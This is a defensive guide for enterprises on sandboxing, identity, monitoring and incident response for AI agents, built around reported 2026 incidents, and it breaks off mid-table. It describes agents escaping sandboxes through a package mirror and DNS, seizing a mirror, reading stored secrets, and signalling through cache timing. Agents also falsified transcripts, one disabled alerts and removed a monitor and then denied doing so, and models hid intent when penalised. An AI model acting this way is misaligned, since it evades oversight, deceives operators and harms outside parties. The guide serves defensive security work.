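A workload has direct access to a destination if the network rules let it open a connection there. It has transitive access if it can get another system to make the connection for it. For example, an agent with no direct access to the internet has transitive access if it is allowed to use a service that can fetch web pages for it.

When companies approve a network destination for an agent, they usually consider what data could leak to it, according to GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026). They also need to consider what the destination can reach, since an agent that takes it over gains the same reach. GitLab notes that the problem also arises outside AI laboratories, in build servers, hosted sandboxes and tool servers.

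An engineer can trace these routes on paper before testing them:

1. List every system the sandbox can contact, including those the platform adds by default, such as logging.
2. For each system, record what it will fetch or forward on request, which credentials it holds and what an agent could reach by taking it over.
3. Add those destinations to the list and repeat step 2 until nothing new appears.
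4. Mark every chain that ends at the internet, at production or at a place where another workload can read.
5. Close the marked chains, then check from inside the sandbox that they are closed.

The usual routes are:

| Route | Why it can lead out | How to limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Package mirror | Fetches packages from public registries | Load packages in advance, or allow contact only with named registries |
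| Web cache | May fetch a live page when it has no copy | Serve stored copies only |
| Name resolution, which turns a name into a network address | Passes queries about unfamiliar names to outside servers | Answer only for listed names |
| Cloud interface | Creates machines and changes network rules for any caller with the right credential | Block it from the sandbox and keep cloud credentials out |
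| Private link to a partner or another office | The network at the far end may have its own internet connection | Treat the far end as an outside destination |
| Logging, metrics and login services | Accept traffic from many systems and may send it on | Give the sandbox its own copy with no onward route |

For mirrors, GitLab also recommends blocking functions that a program installing packages never needs, such as administration and the renewal of access tokens, which OpenAI's agents exploited in June. More broadly, it recommends securing any internal service that untrusted code can reach as if the service were open to the internet.

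### OpenAI's rebuilt research network

After the July escape, OpenAI concluded that blocking direct internet access was not enough when workloads could reach shared services, cloud infrastructure and private links. Its August report describes a new design that assumes any single workload, service or machine may fall to an attacker. Its main changes correspond to faults in the old design:

| Change | Fault it addresses |
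|---|---|
| High-risk or untrusted code runs in sandboxes based on virtual machines | An agent took control of the machine that hosted its sandbox |
| One network layer at the sandbox and a separate one across the cluster | One failed control could open a way out |
| Workloads and services can't alter their own network boundaries | An agent that took over a service could have opened new routes |
| Supporting services are isolated, restricted or replaced | The mirror offered a way round the block on direct connections |
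| AI models regularly attack the environment in tests | Agents found flaws in the mirror before OpenAI did |

Isolating supporting services is the measure most relevant to what happened in July, when the mirror was the main route out. Having two network layers helps only if they fail independently. If both took their rules from the same faulty file, the shared-fault calculation in the previous section would apply.

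OpenAI says that meeting the new standards caused "great cost and delays" to its research. In August, many workloads had yet to move to upgraded environments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

### The incident of 20 September

The rebuilt network soon failed in a way nobody had planned for. On 20 September, an agent in a training run had to identify the author of a blog post from a set of clues. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the agent was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web.

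When the search tool returned nothing useful, the agent tried other search engines and a public chatbot. The direct requests failed, and a web proxy blocked the one to the chatbot. But the environment's name-resolution service could still reach the public internet, and the agent used it to pass questions to the chatbot. It checked the route by asking for the capital of France, then sent 18 more questions. It never identified the author, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026).

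In its safety case, the argument that the run was safe, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it, but stopping the run took about two and a half hours after a reviewer saw the alert. OpenAI then found other cases in which agents had reached outside services through name resolution, and monitoring had not rated all of them as severely as expected (Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*).

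The task was a search exercise, so an enterprise needs strong isolation for more than hacking tests. It also can't rely on training to prevent such behaviour, because OpenAI says the reward signal had already correctly penalised it.

OpenAI abandoned that model's training and paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It added blocks at two independent layers, either of which should have been enough to prevent the incident. It also limited DNS queries to an approved list of domains and record types.

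### What the pause uncovered

During its pause in training, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research environments. It had kept some connections to services for metrics, logging and authentication, and the agents found flaws in "almost every one of these services" that gave them limited internet access (Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*).

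The agents also escaped from microVMs by chaining several flaws, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI addestra l’AI senza Internet dopo le evasioni degli agenti*. In another experiment, they exchanged messages through timing differences in the processor's cache, without a shared file or a network connection. This hardware side channel can cross the boundary between virtual machines on the same computer.

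One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Brotli's developers had corrected the source code in February, before anyone knew the fault was a security problem, but had not released a new version (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). A company that installed every update promptly would still have had the flaw months later.

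OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. It says the attacking agents in its test found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors (Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*). Routes that are difficult to use or that monitoring would detect may still exist. However, researchers gave the agents code and hints, so the test was probably harder on the defences than an ordinary run.

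On 23 October, OpenAI said in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that its most advanced models now train in an "offline world" of saved and indexed web pages. TecnoAndroid reports that Anthropic took a similar step earlier that month. OpenAI's environment is not physically disconnected, and Exame notes that the company accepts that future models may find other gaps.

Outsiders have verified little of this. METR and Redwood Research found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system in a pilot review, but The Straits Times reports that they had not verified the fixes. In November, OpenAI gave four outside evaluators access to its internal systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes assignments covering alignment and monitoring but does not mention network isolation. OpenAI followed with a central stop mechanism in December (CIOL's *OpenAI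 Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*).

### Whether containment can keep up

Cotra, an outside investigator of the July incident, calls focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle". In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, she argues that developers can harden a sandbox, but agents will be much more capable six months later and will keep looking for holes if they still try as hard to cheat.

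Much of the evidence supports her. Before she spoke, agents had got through the mirror again within days of OpenAI's July repairs, and Mythos Preview had saturated the container-escape benchmark within two months of its publication. Later in September, an agent found the route through name resolution despite the August redesign.

Controls that eventually fail can still reduce harm. In July, agents ran code on Hugging Face's production systems. In September, the web proxy blocked the direct request, and the agent ended up with answers from a chatbot. The cases involved different tasks and very different numbers of agents, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the new controls. But an agent can do less through a narrow route than through an open connection.

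Suppose, as an invented example, that a new layer cuts the chance of escape to a hundredth of its old level, and more capable models then double that chance every four months. The chance returns to its old level after log₂ 100, or about 6.6, doublings, which take a little over two years. That delay is worth having, but the company has to use it to find and fix more faults. OpenAI's tests suggest that defenders can use capable models for that too.

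Cotra's argument is strongest against controls that depend on flawless software. Removing a connection is more durable, because even a highly skilled agent can't exploit a service it can't reach. Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos therefore wants such tests "completely air-gapped", or physically separate from the internet (IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox—and caused chaos*). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, doubts that this would be worthwhile for a laboratory, which would have to station research teams at data centres around the world. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports both his view and that of an anonymous OpenAI security engineer, who considers sandboxing difficult but tractable.

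The disagreement is narrower than it sounds. Cotra objects to relying on containment alone, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, also combines sandboxing with alignment, blocking safeguards and monitoring. An enterprise can't change how a supplier's model behaves, so containment is the measure it controls most fully.

### A minimum standard

An enterprise that calls a hosted model can't disconnect everything from the network, because the harness has to reach the model's supplier. The sandbox where the agent's code runs doesn't need that connection. Keeping the sandbox separate from the harness makes the limits below practical. These limits are a suggested minimum, and no official standard sets them out in this form.

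| Control | Staging | Production | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-written code | New virtual machine for each run, deleted afterwards | Virtual machine or microVM for each task | Slower starts; some tools won't work |
| Outbound traffic | None; use stored pages and stand-in systems | Approved destinations only, enforced outside the sandbox | Agent can't consult a new site until someone approves it |
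| Packages | Separate mirror, loaded before the run | Read-only access; mirror contacts only named registries | New packages and urgent fixes may have to wait |
| Name resolution | Internal test names only | Listed names only | Work stops when a supplier changes its address |
| Network and cloud settings | No access from the sandbox | No access from the sandbox | Agent can't do infrastructure work without a separate, approved process |
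| Escape tests | Before the first run and after each change | After each change and at least twice a year | Specialist time and some delayed releases |

The escape tests should also cover the test software. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes SandboxEval, which checks a test framework for data leaks, unauthorised file changes and unwanted network access while the framework runs code from a model. The same checks suit an enterprise's staging environment.

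Staging can be stricter than production because nobody depends on its output, but an agent that has worked only with stored pages may struggle with live ones, so it needs closer supervision during its first weeks in production. In production, the approved list will cause the most complaints, and staff will want to add broad entries such as a whole code-hosting site. Each entry should allow only the narrowest service that does the job and have an owner who removes it when the work ends.

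An agent that only drafts text from documents it receives, and can't run code, doesn't need a virtual machine. It still needs limits on outbound network traffic if its harness can open links or load images, since either can carry data out.

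## Agent identity and authority

Network limits determine which systems an agent can contact, but those systems still need rules about what it may do there. To apply such rules, a payment system, for example, must identify the calling agent, the party it is working for and its task. At best, an ordinary password or API key identifies only the agent.

### Why an agent needs its own identity

The quickest way to connect an agent is to lend it an employee's login. The payment system then records that Maria in accounts paid an invoice, even when the agent paid it. In August 2026 NIST warned against this practice. According to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, NIST considers it a legal and privacy problem as well as a security one, because finance and medical records often require proof of who acted. It is also unclear who acted when an agent runs on a laptop under its user's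 account.

Giving the agent a powerful login of its own creates a different problem, because people who use the agent can have it do things they aren't authorised to do themselves. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe an agent that installs security updates and can write to almost any file. An insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The insider has no right to touch the logs, but nobody checks this, and the agent deletes them because its credential is genuine and its permissions allow it.

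The systems an agent uses therefore need to identify both the agent and the person it is acting for. OpenAI recommends building an agent's identity from parts that include its software, the runtime (the process that carries out its work) and the current task. Two runs of the invoice agent would then share a software record but have different task identifiers, so an investigator could tell them apart.

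ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend keeping a register of approved agents and denying access to any agent or key that isn't on it. If a department sets up an agent without telling anyone, the agent gets no access until someone reviews it.

Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI* quotes NIST's list of poor practices in early deployments: shared credentials, static tokens, overly broad access and too many human approvals. NIST drew its topics from public comments and discussions with people in the field, not from a random sample of enterprises, so the list doesn't show how common each practice is.

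### One request, from start to expiry

Suppose Maria asks the invoice agent to pay 40 approved invoices. The sequence below follows OpenAI's guide and *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft written for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The amounts and times are invented.

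1. Maria signs in and starts the task. An authorization server, which issues access tokens for the company's systems, asks her to approve the access that the agent needs. She never gives the agent her password.
2. The runtime proves what it is. An identity service checks which software it is running and where, then issues a short-lived credential linked to a private key. The runtime proves that it holds the key, so a thief who copies only the credential can't use it.
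3. The authorization server issues a task token that names both Maria and the agent. It permits payments of up to £5,000 each to suppliers on file, until noon.
4. The harness exchanges the task token for a narrower credential. This one works only with the payment system, permits only payments and lasts ten minutes.
5. The payment system checks every payment against the credential and its own rules.
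6. The credential expires. The harness can get another while the task token is valid, but a new task needs a new token.

An attempt to renew a contract should fail at step 5, but the payment system can refuse it only if someone has written the limit in a form that software can check. A renewal bill from an approved vendor may look just like an ordinary invoice. Requiring an existing purchase order for every payment would catch most of these cases.

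Translating a task into specific permissions is outside the scope of the draft by Kasselman and colleagues. This may be the hardest part of the process, since people usually describe tasks in ordinary language without stating the limits.

They do require that the credentials never enter the model's context. The harness or a separate credential service holds them, so planted text can't make the model reveal them. The check at step 5 is still needed, because the harness would also attach a valid credential to a harmful request.

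### Which standards are ready

Most of the sequence relies on standards that companies already use for people and software. OAuth gives a program limited access to act for a user. SPIFFE gives each running program, or workload, an identity it can prove. WIMSE, an IETF working group, is developing related standards for workloads that communicate across systems.

| Step | Standard | Status in late 2026 |
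|---|---|---|
| User approves access | OAuth 2.0 | In wide use |
| Runtime proves its identity | SPIFFE | In wide use |
| Runtime proves its identity across systems | WIMSE workload credentials | Draft; the working group's last call for comments was under way in July |
| Task token names user and agent | OAuth access token | Published, but without a method for turning a task into limits |
| Exchange for a narrower credential | OAuth token exchange | Published |
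| Resource checks the action | The resource's own rules, using the token | In use; rules vary between companies |
| Warning that access has changed | OpenID's Continuous Access Evaluation Profile | Version 1.0 is final |

The WIMSE group has adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own version, which is still a work in progress. Kasselman and colleagues work for companies that sell agents, cloud services or identity products, including OpenAI, AWS and Okta. They favour combining existing standards over inventing new ones. In the IETF's notes on its July discussion, most speakers supported the draft, but one objected that it mixed up definitions, and another doubted that every agent is a workload.

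In February, NIST asked in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) whether an agent's identity should be fixed or change with each task, and how to issue and revoke its keys. The paper drew more than 600 responses. NIST published ten design principles on 27 October, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. They call for a distinct identity for each agent, minimal and temporary access, and records that the agent can't alter.

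NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet meet all ten principles, and it hasn't yet published its detailed practice guide. A supplier that claims to comply with "NIST's standard for agent identity" is therefore overstating what NIST has published. The supplier may still follow some of the principles, so the buyer should ask which ones and how.

### How long a suspended agent keeps its access

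Suspending an agent doesn't automatically cancel the tokens it already holds. If a token has a lifetime of *L* and is *a* minutes old when the company suspends the agent, the token remains usable for

*L* − *a*

unless someone revokes it. A 60-minute token issued just before the suspension works for almost another hour. A one-year token works for almost another year. If tokens are of random age, the averages are 30 minutes and six months.

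In an hour, an agent that made one payment of £5,000 a minute could send out £300,000.

A suspended agent can also keep its access for longer than the last token's lifetime. Suppose the task token lasts eight hours and the harness can exchange it for 60-minute credentials. If the exchange service has no record of the suspension, it can issue a fresh credential just before the task token expires, and the agent keeps its access for almost nine hours.

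How soon a revocation takes effect depends on how the resource checks tokens. Some tokens carry all the information needed to check them, so a resource can accept them without contacting anyone. For other tokens, the resource asks the authorization server whether they are still active. The examples below assume that the company suspends the agent and revokes the token at 10:00:

| Token issued just before 10:00 | How the resource checks it | When access ends |
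|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token | Checks the signature and expiry time itself | About 11:00 |
| 60-minute token | Same, but acts on a revocation notice that arrives two minutes later | 10:02 |
| 60-minute token | Asks the authorization server about every request | At the next request |
| One-year token | Checks the signature and expiry time itself | About a year later |

Checking every request with the authorization server is the safest of these options, but it adds a delay and stops work when the server is down. A reasonable compromise is to check every payment and rely on short lifetimes for routine reading. The resource also has to discard its stored decisions. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that an agent may otherwise keep acting on an old "allow" after its permissions have changed.

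OpenAI says that suspending an agent should block new credentials, end the agent's tasks and sessions, and notify downstream systems. Revoking a credential doesn't halt work already under way, so the enterprise needs a separate way to stop that work. It should rehearse the whole process with a test agent and record when each system starts refusing requests.

Some older systems accept only long-lived keys. Kasselman and colleagues consider them unsuitable for agents because anyone who has a key can use it and replacing it is difficult. If the company can't avoid them, a credential service can hold the key and make the call for the agent, which then needs only a short-lived token for that service. Short lifetimes also help when a credential leaks. In 2026 agents repeatedly used keys they had found in public places, and most would probably have been useless if they had expired after an hour.

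Official guidance on incidents may not cover agents' access. In the TechRadar opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga points out that guidance published in October by NIST and two other US agencies names the model, harness, host and network as layers to monitor, but not access grants or tokens. That guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test advanced agents, so an enterprise needs its own list of grants and tokens to revoke.

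### Delegation to sub-agents

An agent may split its work among sub-agents. Letting them all use its credential is easy, but every request then appears to come from the main agent. A participant at the IETF's July meeting presented a proposal to record each handover separately. Others replied that linking credentials to private keys, or using existing OAuth features, should prevent the sharing in the first place.

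According to NHIMG's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance*, OAuth can represent one party acting for another, but it doesn't fully cover cases where one agent delegates to a second, which then calls a third.

Authority should shrink at each handover. A sub-agent should receive only the permissions that its parent has and that the subtask needs:

sub-agent's authority = parent's authority ∩ what the subtask needs

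Its credential should also expire no later than its parent's. For Maria's invoices, the result might be:

| Agent | Permissions | Expires |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent | Read 40 invoices and their purchase orders, look up exchange rates, pay up to £60,000 in total | 12:00 |
| Sub-agent that matches invoices to orders | Read the same documents, look up exchange rates | 11:00 |
| Its own sub-agent for currencies | Look up exchange rates | 10:30 |

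The matching agent has no permission to make payments, even if a hostile invoice manipulates it. But it can still pass a false result back to the invoice agent, so the payment system has to check the amount and supplier itself.

Narrowing each agent's permissions doesn't enforce a limit that several agents share. If the invoice agent gives five sub-agents permission to pay up to £60,000 each, none has more authority than its parent, but together they could pay £300,000. The payment system should count all their payments against the original task's limit.

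ASD's ACSC and its partners would prohibit agents from changing their own privileges. They would let agents delegate without approval only if each grant has an expiry time and a record of the chain behind it. With that record, the company can find and cancel every credential that came from a suspended agent. Doing this is harder when work crosses into another organisation, which may define permissions differently. One participant at the IETF meeting cautioned that authority doesn't always shrink in such cases.

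### What a person should approve

Approval makes most sense for actions that do serious damage or are hard to reverse. ASD's ACSC and its partners name system resets, outbound network traffic and deletion of critical records, and they want a person to review any request to delete logs before it is carried out. OpenAI adds payments, changes to production systems and messages to customers. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, because an agent that decides this can exempt itself.

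An approval request should describe the effect of the action. For example, it could state that the invoice agent will pay £4,800 to a named supplier, and that the supplier's account number changed yesterday after an external email. "Allow the invoice agent to use the payment system?" gives the approver almost no useful information. OpenAI recommends showing the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. It would also help to show where the key facts came from.

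A click in the agent's own window is weak evidence of approval. Kasselman and colleagues require the authorization server to confirm the approval, for example through a notification on the approver's phone, before it grants access. An automatic email reply, which Astra sometimes treated as permission in AISI's test, can't make the authorization server issue a token. However, Kasselman and colleagues concede that their suggested protocol doesn't fit mid-task approvals well.

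### Approval fatigue

People who receive a constant stream of requests may start approving them without reading them. @IT reports that NIST compares this to multi-factor authentication fatigue, in which users accept login prompts on their phones by reflex. NIST also warns that overusing approvals can weaken accountability, because the records show that a person approved something they barely looked at.

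The comparison is plausible, but it doesn't measure how quickly attention declines. The closest figure is the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers caught, which doesn't show how much fatigue contributed to the misses. That rate is still low enough that a company shouldn't rely on human approval alone to stop a damaging action.

Fewer requests would give approvers more time for each one. Suppose the invoice agent sends Maria 200 requests a day and she spends 30 seconds on each, or 100 minutes in total. If fixed rules handle the 190 payments that match a purchase order and go to an unchanged account, she can spend ten minutes on each of the remaining ten in the same total time.

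NIST also describes a "flight plan", a set of actions that someone approves in advance. Maria could approve the 40 payments as a batch, and anything outside the batch would stop. This works well for predictable jobs, but for open-ended ones people will be tempted to approve a plan that permits almost anything.

In a trial by Deutsche Telekom and Vodafone, AI models turn contracts into network access rules. According to Biometric Update, only high-risk identity changes need a person's approval. The companies also do a dry run, introduce changes gradually and feed the system conflicting data to expose mistakes. These checks reduce the reliance on one person's attention, but the published account is the companies' own and describes a proof of concept.

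### Automated reviewers and enforced rules

A company can also have another AI model review an agent's actions, as Anthropic's auto mode does. The reviewing model may detect that an invoice doesn't fit the supplier's usual business, which a payment limit would miss. But its judgement can be wrong, and text in the invoice may influence it.

An enforced rule applies the same way every time, however persuasive the agent's explanation is. If the payment system refuses anything over £5,000 without a second approval, an agent can't get a larger payment through by arguing for it. But the rule checks only the amount and the approval, so it would allow payment of a fraudulent invoice for £4,900.

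ASD's ACSC and its partners suggest that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. Agreement among the agents means little if they share a model or a misleading document. It is better to use rules to block effects that must never happen automatically, and have a reviewing agent look for suspicious cases among the actions the rules permit. The reviewing agent can send those cases to a person, but it should not be able to raise a payment limit or grant itself an exception.

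## Monitoring, evidence and stopping an agent

Payment limits and reviewing models produce warnings as well as refusals, and a warning is useful only if somebody acts on it. In 2026, OpenAI missed some early warnings about its test agents and failed to act on others, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

### What OpenAI knew, and when

Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board in the package mirror and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. The internet access should have been reason enough to stop the affected runs, because it showed that their isolation had failed. OpenAI's August report doesn't identify anyone who had the authority to stop those runs at that stage.

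On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which services respond. Responders traced it to the ExploitGym test and found that agents were using the mirror to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

The responders' findings about the mirror were reason enough to stop the agents on 27 June. Agents had gained administrator access to the mirror the evening before, and OpenAI dates the first commands they are known to have run there to 29 June, so a stop on 27 June would have been early enough to prevent those commands. The staff may have reasoned that agents in a hacking test are supposed to scan machines, but this sweep was inside OpenAI's research environment. OpenAI's report includes none of its employees' reasoning, an omission Mowshowitz criticises, so outsiders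 can't tell why the staff made that decision.

On 5 July, after the mirror had gone down, responders found that somebody had taken it over with administrator rights. They had a rebuilt mirror online within five and a half hours of opening the incident, and tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not know about the message board at the time or realise how significant it was. The on-call staff had known about it since 27 June, so the information had apparently not reached their leaders. The tests should not have resumed until someone could explain what the agents had done with nine days of administrator access and had checked for other ways out.

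The last alert, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, concerned unusual requests to systems that manage identities and access. By 14:43 agents were reading stored secrets, 956 in all. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert.

AISI responded much faster to its own incident later that month, ending every run and isolating the machines within an hour of the alert. But its agents had been acting against outsiders for up to three days by then, because AISI relied on general security monitoring and had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. In June, by contrast, OpenAI had an early alert but let the run continue.

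### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI now expects its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity if they receive an urgent alert about it and can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If staff had been paged immediately on 19 July and had followed this rule, they would have paused the runs about two hours before agents started reading secrets.

The rule might not have helped on 27 June, because the responders weren't in doubt about the alert. They knew what had caused it and considered the cause acceptable. A company that adopts the rule should therefore state that "it's only a test" explains an alert but doesn't make it false.

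A definition of what counts as an incident would also help. The one in the October guidance from NIST and two other US agencies covers significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls on an agent's task or on human oversight, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*. The May internet access and the June message board both seem to qualify, even though neither had yet harmed an outsider.

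The rule was tested early, on 20 September, when an agent in training reached the internet through name resolution. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Stopping the run still took about two and a half hours.

The person on call should be able to pause an agent without asking anyone. If the alert is false, a pause delays invoice processing by a few hours, but if it is real, waiting for a manager's permission could do far more harm. Resuming the agent should require approval from someone who doesn't depend on its output.

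### Records the agent can't change

Responders can decide quickly only if they can see what the agent did. OpenAI's guide for enterprises lists the minimum records to keep. Goli (2026), in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI*, adds that investigators also need to know what the agent read before it acted. The table combines the two and suggests where to collect each record for the invoice agent:

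| Record | Where to collect it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Who started the task, and which agent ran it | Authorization server | Maria; invoice agent |
| Tool call and the credential it used | Gateway between the harness and the tools | Request to pay £4,800 |
| Destination | Network proxy and name-resolution service outside the sandbox | Payment system |
| Approval or refusal, and the rule applied | Authorization server or payment system | Allowed: under £5,000 |
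| Result | The system that changed | £4,800 sent, with the account number |
| Documents and messages read | Harness, checked against the mailbox's own log | Invoice from an outside sender |

Every record should carry the same task number, so that a responder can follow one payment from Maria's request to the bank. The systems should send their records to a separate store where neither the agent nor anyone who administers the agent's systems can edit or delete old entries.

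The secrets that agents read on 19 July included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. An enterprise should keep the passwords and keys for its monitoring tool in a store that no agent's environment can reach.

An agent may also weaken monitoring during ordinary work. *OpenAI Agents Silenced Security Team Alerts, Removed Misalignment Monitor* (Kovacs, 2026) describes two cases in which OpenAI's coding agents treated routine instructions as permission to do so. According to The Vanguard USA, one agent justified turning off automatic security alerts with an earlier instruction not to send Slack messages to OpenAI's team. The other removed a monitor from a user's code because the example it was following didn't have one. When the user asked, it denied removing anything.

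Neither case involved an attacker. An enterprise can guard against both by requiring a person to approve any change to monitoring and by treating silence from the monitoring system as a fault. For example, a scheduled job could trigger a harmless test alert every hour, and the security team would investigate if one failed to arrive.

A drawback of complete records is that they contain the personal and commercial data in invoices and emails. OpenAI recommends keeping references and decisions but as little of the content as possible. Goli would also record less about an agent that only summarises public documents than about one that can move money.

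### Checking the agent's own account

A transcript is a log of what an agent read, wrote and did during a run. Wijk and colleagues assessed transcripts from the July incident and found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different records.

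Either way, an agent's own transcript needs independent confirmation. If an investigator had picked 20 of those transcripts at random, the chance that at least one was partly false would have been about

1 − 0.93²⁰ ≈ 77%

The agents in that case were trying to fool a scorer, so the rate is probably much lower for an agent that processes invoices. But checking the transcript takes little effort when the other records exist. If the transcript shows 40 payments and the payment system shows 41, the responder should trust the payment system and treat the difference as a separate alert. Asking the agent is no substitute for this check, as the false denial about the monitor showed.

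### What written reasoning adds

Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they act. Another model can check this text for signs of trouble, and may find a plan before the agent carries it out. The text can also help an investigator tell a mistake from a knowing violation of the agent's limits, a difference that network records can't show.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes monitoring models' reasoning to catch those that subverted coding tests or deceived users. It also warns against penalising models for "bad thoughts". When OpenAI did this, most of the misbehaviour continued and the models hid their intent. A supplier that wants to keep this source of evidence therefore has to avoid training such thoughts away.

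A buyer usually can't check whether the supplier has avoided this, and instead of the raw reasoning may get a summary written by another model, or nothing. Even the outside investigators OpenAI invited could publish only thirty verbatim snippets, because OpenAI wanted to protect its intellectual property.

If the customer can see an agent's reasoning, and the agent writes about getting round a restriction, that is a good reason to stop it. But innocent-looking reasoning doesn't clear an agent whose actions look wrong, especially if its model, like Astra, has some control over what its reasoning contains. A buyer should ask whether the supplier monitors the reasoning of customers' agents, and how soon it would report a problem.

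### How layered monitoring works

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) sets out four automated layers, which use more computing power as a case becomes more suspicious:

1. Probes scan the model's internal activity and flag anything that might be a concern.
2. A reviewing model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use.
3. An investigating agent reads the full history and reconstructs what happened.
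4. For sensitive work, an automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

The later layers look at whole sequences because single actions can mislead. In a post about long-running models, OpenAI describes one that spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox so it could upload its work to GitHub, whereas earlier models had given up.

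The layers also deal with false alarms. Suppose an enterprise's agents take 10,000 actions a day, two of which are harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The share of alerts that are real is

(2 × 0.9) / (2 × 0.9 + 9,998 × 0.01) ≈ 1.8%

Staff would soon learn to ignore such a monitor. If a second reviewer dismisses 98% of the false alerts and keeps 95% of the real ones, only about four alerts a day remain, and about 46% of them are real. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a strict pause rule is practical only after a company filters its alerts.

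OpenAI also sends the reviewing model a random 5% of the traffic that the probes don't flag. If an agent misbehaves in one conversation that the probes miss, the sample has a 5% chance of including it. If the agent misbehaves in 60 such conversations, the chance that the sample includes at least one is about 95%. Sampling is therefore likely to catch an agent that misbehaves repeatedly, but it will probably miss a single incident, even a disastrous one.

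Monitoring can also be too slow to prevent large losses. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI checks agents at the end of each turn and whenever they condense their earlier work, both in training runs of its most advanced models and when its staff use Codex. It is moving to checks at least every 30 minutes. OpenAI aims to notify staff within another 30 minutes, and the pause rule allows 30 more. Even if everything works as planned, an agent could act for 90 minutes before the pause. At one £5,000 payment a minute, that would cost £450,000, so monitoring can't replace a cap in the payment system.

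### Whether the new monitor would have prevented the breach

OpenAI said in August that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. In October it reported that, in a replay of the recorded activity, an alert came about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and over 30 hours before the breach. OpenAI had not switched these monitors on for the July tests, and nobody outside the company has published a validation of the replay.

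The claim remains an untested counterfactual. A replay can show that a monitor detects behaviour its developers already know about, but not how it would handle the next incident or what the staff would have done. Paging someone earlier would have helped only if that person had stopped the run, and on 27 June the people who investigated the alert let the run continue. The September detection is better evidence for the monitor because it happened during a live run, though it is a single case and OpenAI is again the source.

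### A response plan

OpenAI's guide divides incident response into stopping, containing, recovering and learning. The plan below is more detailed and uses the 2026 incidents to show what each step involves.

1. **Stop the work.** Halt the agent and its sub-agents, and cancel anything in a queue, such as a payment scheduled for tonight. The company needs a list of everywhere the agent runs. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work by the model family behind the intrusion, then found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July.
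2. **Revoke its authority.** This is a separate act from stopping the work. Replace every key the agent could have read, because deleting its accounts is not enough if it holds a signing key that can create new ones, as OpenAI's agents did in July.
3. **Contain the damage.** Block the tool, destination or shared service involved, and save the logs and disks before wiping anything. Then clear out whatever the agent left in shared storage, where another agent could find it.
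4. **Check for outside effects.** Search the network and payment records for other organisations the agent contacted, accounts it created and files it published. OpenAI found the stolen Hugging Face credentials among files it had preserved from an outside account.
5. **Notify those affected.** Contact their security teams directly and say what happened, what is still unknown and how to reach the responders. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what its agent had left there and to inform the users it had approached. Legal deadlines may also apply.
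6. **Restore service.** Repair the affected records, close the route the agent used, and test from inside the agent's environment that it is closed. Start again with less access than before.

Software can carry out parts of the first two steps automatically if the actions are narrow and someone has approved them in advance. OpenAI recommends leaving serious or ambiguous cases to people.

### A four-hour exercise

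OpenAI advises companies to run practice exercises before they give agents broad autonomy, and to include a compromised tool and an attempted transfer of sensitive data. The exercise below includes both, and uses a test copy of the invoice agent, a stand-in payment system and invented bank details. The participants know the date but not the scenario.

| Time | What happens | Who responds | They pass if they |
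|---|---|---|---|
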